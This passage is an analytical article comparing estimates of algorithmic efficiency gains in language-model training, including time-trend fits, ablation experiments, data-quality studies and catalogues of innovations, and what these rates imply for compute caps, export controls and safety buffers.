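Fable 5's 17% cut in steps is not comparable with the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 achieved for METR. Prime Intellect's agents started from a version that people had already improved on by a fifth, so the agents had evidence that better methods existed, and their training data may have described some of them. METR's agents started from record 78, which already included nearly two years of improvements. Fewer steps don't guarantee less time, since each step can take longer. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 50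 steps after a day, so small differences between models mean little.

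## How large the gains are in total and what they are credited to

The speedrun's total gain was measured, but nobody has kept a similar record for language models in general. Researchers instead estimate the total from old test results or small experiments. Their estimates of the yearly reduction in training compute needed for a given capability range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60.

### A time trend fitted to old models

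Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few standard collections of text. They then took the scaling law behind Chinchilla, which relates a model's loss L to its size and the amount of training text, and added the year of publication:

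L = A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year and Y₀ a reference year. A, B, α and β determine how the loss falls as N and D grow. The two exponential factors increase the value of each parameter and each token over time. With a = 0.3, for instance, one parameter would be worth 1.35 parameters from the year before. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

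The equation contains no information about what changed from one year to the next, so any improvement that parameters and tokens don't explain counts as algorithmic progress, including gains from cleaner text and more favourable test settings.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. In their preferred version, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, or grows about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to 3. They calculate that better algorithms from 2014 to 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more training compute. Later papers often date this figure from 2012, when the team's data begin. Developers also used about a million times more actual compute, so this accounts for most of the progress.

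They urge caution about the 22,000-fold estimate, since no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The estimate is also very uncertain, because their 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the shorter doubling time gives a 17-million-fold gain and the longer one gives a 190-fold gain.

The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Parker Whitfill, now at METR, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

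### What experiments can account for

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. Their small model with all the changes combined was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, because the separate gains overlapped. Most single changes, such as a newer activation function, were worth less than a factor of 2. The researchers then multiplied their result by published estimates for three things they had not tested: a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. That brings the total gain to about 76-fold, still a factor of 290 short of 22,000.

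Scale seems to explain most of the missing factor. A Transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening, and by the compute budgets of 2017 it was already worth about 77 times more compute. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
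|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's advice on size | 352 |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they count | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the total.

Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at only about 7x. Their equation gave it nearly the same advantage at every scale, so when larger Transformers pulled further ahead, the extra gain could be counted as progress over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that if developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of compute, the method would still have shown algorithmic progress until 2025.

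Newer models tend to be larger, which Ho and colleagues admit makes the two effects hard to separate. A fit could still separate them in principle, because researchers publish small models as well as large ones every year.

The figure of 3,360 is uncertain too. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better-tuned ones might narrow the gap. Before the revision, the same approach gave more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which seemed to account for the entire gain of 22,000. The new total is lower than that by a factor of 6.5. Better data, inventions that nobody tested, or an error in the slope could explain the difference.

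### Why the same models improve by 63% a year or not at all

A compute-equivalent gain compares a new method with an older one. If the gain depends on scale, the choice of older method can determine how fast progress appears to be.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute their developers use. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Compared with an LSTM, the gain then grows by 63% a year, which implies that it rises with roughly the 0.35th power of compute (4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.6). Compared with a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain is 2 at any scale. If the series starts with a 100-fold gain over the LSTM, three years look like this:

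| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

Nobody invents anything during these three years, but developers get larger gains from an old invention by spending more on it. Someone who measures against LSTMs will therefore record exponential progress even if all research has stopped.

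The extrapolation is sensitive to the exponent of 0.35. Over five orders of magnitude, a 25% error in that exponent would change the total nearly threefold.

People with less compute have therefore gained less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would have given in ten years.

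### Yearly rates that hold different things fixed

Several estimates put the yearly gain at a factor of about 3 or 4, but Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence. Besides Ho's trend, he cites a 2025 study of prices, also led by Gundlach. It found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold for open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. That decline is weak evidence about training. Byrnes thinks its main cause is distillation, in which companies train small models on the output of the largest ones, so the small models improve as the largest do.

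His other example is a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which includes running models more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more processors, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40% because they spend more time exchanging data. Engineers who get the share back to 60% have done real work, but anyone who counts compute has already counted the benefit.

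A later study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI used benchmark scores instead of loss. It put models that had taken different tests on one scale and assumed that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. The study attributed any further rise over time to better software. Its main estimate of this software gain is a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on the model family used. Much of that uncertainty comes from how steeply capability rises with the logarithm of compute, which the study estimated from only 12 Llama models. Two other methods in the study gave factors of 10 and 20.

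Chaojun Xiao and co-authors at Tsinghua University proposed the "densing law" in December 2024. They define a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. They report that the highest density doubles every three to three and a half months, or grows 11- to 16-fold a year. But density also rises when a developer trains a small model for longer, which takes more compute. LLaMA-13B, for example, roughly matched GPT-3 with one-thirteenth of the parameters, but training it still took a quarter of the compute.

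The highest rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold. He expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

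One critic objected that models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result. Many people believe that their developers made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute, so that almost any later model looks like a great advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, came out about a week after Grok 3 and scored in the same range with far less compute by Scher's figures, but the field's methods had not changed greatly in that week.

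Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models were mainly responsible, but still considered the method unreliable because the rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000. The method seems unreliable to us too, since picking the model with the lowest compute at each score also means picking models whose compute has been underestimated.

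| Estimate | Factor per year | What stays fixed | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Loss, compared with an LSTM | Training compute |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | about 3 | Loss on standard texts | Training compute |
| Price study that Byrnes cites | about 3 | Benchmark scores | Price of running open models, after hardware gains |
| Study on linked benchmarks, from Epoch AI | about 6 | Position on a combined scale | Training compute |
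| Densing law | 11 to 16 | Benchmark scores | Parameters |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | Score on one index | Training compute of the cheapest model so far |

Scher tried to measure how fast other developers catch up with a level of capability that someone has already reached. These followers can copy published methods and train on the output of larger models. Many of their recent models also write long chains of thought, which use more compute at run time and offset part of the saving in training compute. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, and its efficiency probably improves more slowly than that of followers.

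### How much comes from better data

Ho's equation can't separate the effects of better methods and better text on how much a model learns from each token. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the two separately. They chose representative training recipes and public web text collections from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on the combinations. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different texts aren't comparable.

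At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest training text to the newest improved models as much as using 12.0 times more compute, while switching from the oldest training recipe to the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times more. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger sample of the web, filtered by a trained classifier to keep the text most likely to improve a model.

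Together, better text and better recipes gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give 44×, so the gains overlap here as well. Patel and Han call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. They calculated this at one compute budget with a single run per combination, so it doesn't establish how the compute savings combine.

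The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a newer collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText. Its variety probably helps little on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and the two might have ranked differently on a programming test.

Patel and Han also doubt that the ratio holds for large models. Poor text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb more, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it on. Many newer recipes also serve mainly to prevent crashes and instability in large training runs, a benefit that can't be measured in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their result is good evidence that data mattered a great deal, but the experiment is too small to support the full claim in the title.

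Other accounts of progress since GPT-2 disagree about both the total and the causes. Byrnes roughly splits the 600-fold fall in cost between GPT-2 and Karpathy's nanochat into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware. Excluding cheaper hardware, the fall is 100-fold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit algorithms with a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. Training time also depends on hardware, which may explain some of the difference.

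### Ho's reply to his critics

Writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, Ho accepted much of the criticism. He now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer and that better data accounts for a large part of the gains. He also agrees that some of the measured progress came from scaling up a few old inventions.

Yet his own estimate went up. His best guess, including all training after pretraining, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He acknowledges that this rate is difficult to accept, because it implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs.

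Distillation could account for some of the progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But Ho points out that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress. Scaling up training compute doesn't explain all of the progress either, since capabilities had kept rising over the previous year without much growth in compute.

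As a simpler check, he compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same training compute and scores far higher on MMLU. He uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in older GPT models to estimate a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. This range is easier to defend than 10-fold because it comes from models with similar compute and needs no extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. It may still include gains from distillation and from training aimed at benchmark questions.

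All these estimates rely on models whose developers have published enough information about them. Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the biggest unknowns about AI progress is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the leading companies, and they ask the companies to publish that rate.

### Who made the innovations, and with how much compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identified 36 pretraining innovations behind two well-documented open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. Companies produced 29 of the innovations, and academic groups produced the other 7, including the AdamW optimizer and FlashAttention.

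| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Google's team developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight processors, using less than a thousandth of the compute later used to train LLaMA-7B. The compute used to develop such innovations has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, faster than the price of compute has fallen. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and engineers can test them without training a whole model.

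The figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research behind these papers took more compute than Barnett counts. But the discoveries themselves may have required less than he counts. For raising the base in rotary encoding, he lists a September 2023 paper from Meta that used 10²² FLOP. The Reddit user bloc97 had posted the same change about three months earlier, without any fine-tuning. Barnett's catalogue omits YaRN, although DeepSeek-V3 uses it.

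Barnett notes that a catalogue built from the citations of two companies will tend to favour those companies' researchers. His catalogue also covers only pretraining, so it omits prompting, harnesses and fine-tuning. Within pretraining, though, companies fairly clearly did most of the work, and much of it was cheap by their standards.

### What follows for limits on training compute

Some governments restrict exports of AI chips, and some proposals would require developers to report or stop training runs that use more than a certain amount of compute. These measures work less well if better methods let people reach the same capabilities with less compute.

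Barnett asked how many of the 36 innovations he studied could have been developed under a strict cap on computing resources. Researchers could still have developed about half of them if no project had been able to use more compute than GPT-2's training. They could also have developed about half under a cap of eight H100 processors, but not the same half. Methods for spreading a training run over thousands of processors need few FLOP to test, so the first cap would have allowed them, but they need more processors than the second allows.

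He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If anything, his count overstates their effect, because researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. But on current trends, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s to develop, and caps at that level would start to matter.

Barnett's count treats every discovery as equally valuable, which is doubtful because a discovery's value can depend on the scale at which it is used. The Transformer is well within the GPT-2 cap, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of its value appears only at large scale. A cap can therefore leave an invention available and still remove most of its benefit. In Gundlach and colleagues' example of growth at 63% a year, freezing compute would stop the growth completely. A cap could also keep new inventions from being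 recognized, since a method that looks useless in small tests may never be tested at large scale.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested whether efficiency gains depend on scale, using two sizes of a small GPT model. Methods they expected to help at any scale together improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times. Methods they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. They conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it.

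It isn't always clear whether a method's gain depends on scale. Sanderson and colleagues class mixture-of-experts designs as dependent on scale and estimate their gain at a factor of about 7, while Gundlach's team assumes a factor of 2 at every scale. If Patel and Han are right about data, a cap would barely affect one of the largest sources of progress, because cleaner text already helps small models and may help them most.

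The yearly rate decides how long a fixed threshold stays useful. Suppose a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP keeps some dangerous ability out of reach today. Three years later, reaching the same ability would take:

| Yearly factor | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1.57 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

At the highest rate, a developer would need about a hundredth of the compute that Meta used for LLaMA-7B, which is hard to believe. Rates for catching up also depend on someone else having already trained the larger model. If a limit applied to everyone, followers would have no stronger model to copy, and progress below the limit would probably be slower. Export controls on a few countries don't have this effect, because companies elsewhere keep training larger models.

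Limits on training compute have another weakness that none of these rates fully captures. People can improve a finished model with little extra compute, so a model that was safely below a threshold at release may later cross it.

For this reason, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer. A developer would release a model only if its abilities fell short of a dangerous level by enough to cover the improvements others were likely to make. If an ability becomes dangerous in plain models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and later techniques improve a model as much as 10 times more training compute would, then a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is already at the limit.

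It is hard to choose a margin for future techniques because the gain from a single technique can differ more than tenfold between benchmarks, and nobody knows how several gains would combine on an untested task. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest it when a new technique appears and restrict access if necessary. A developer that publishes the parameters can't take them back, so its margin has to cover any technique people invent while the model is still in use.
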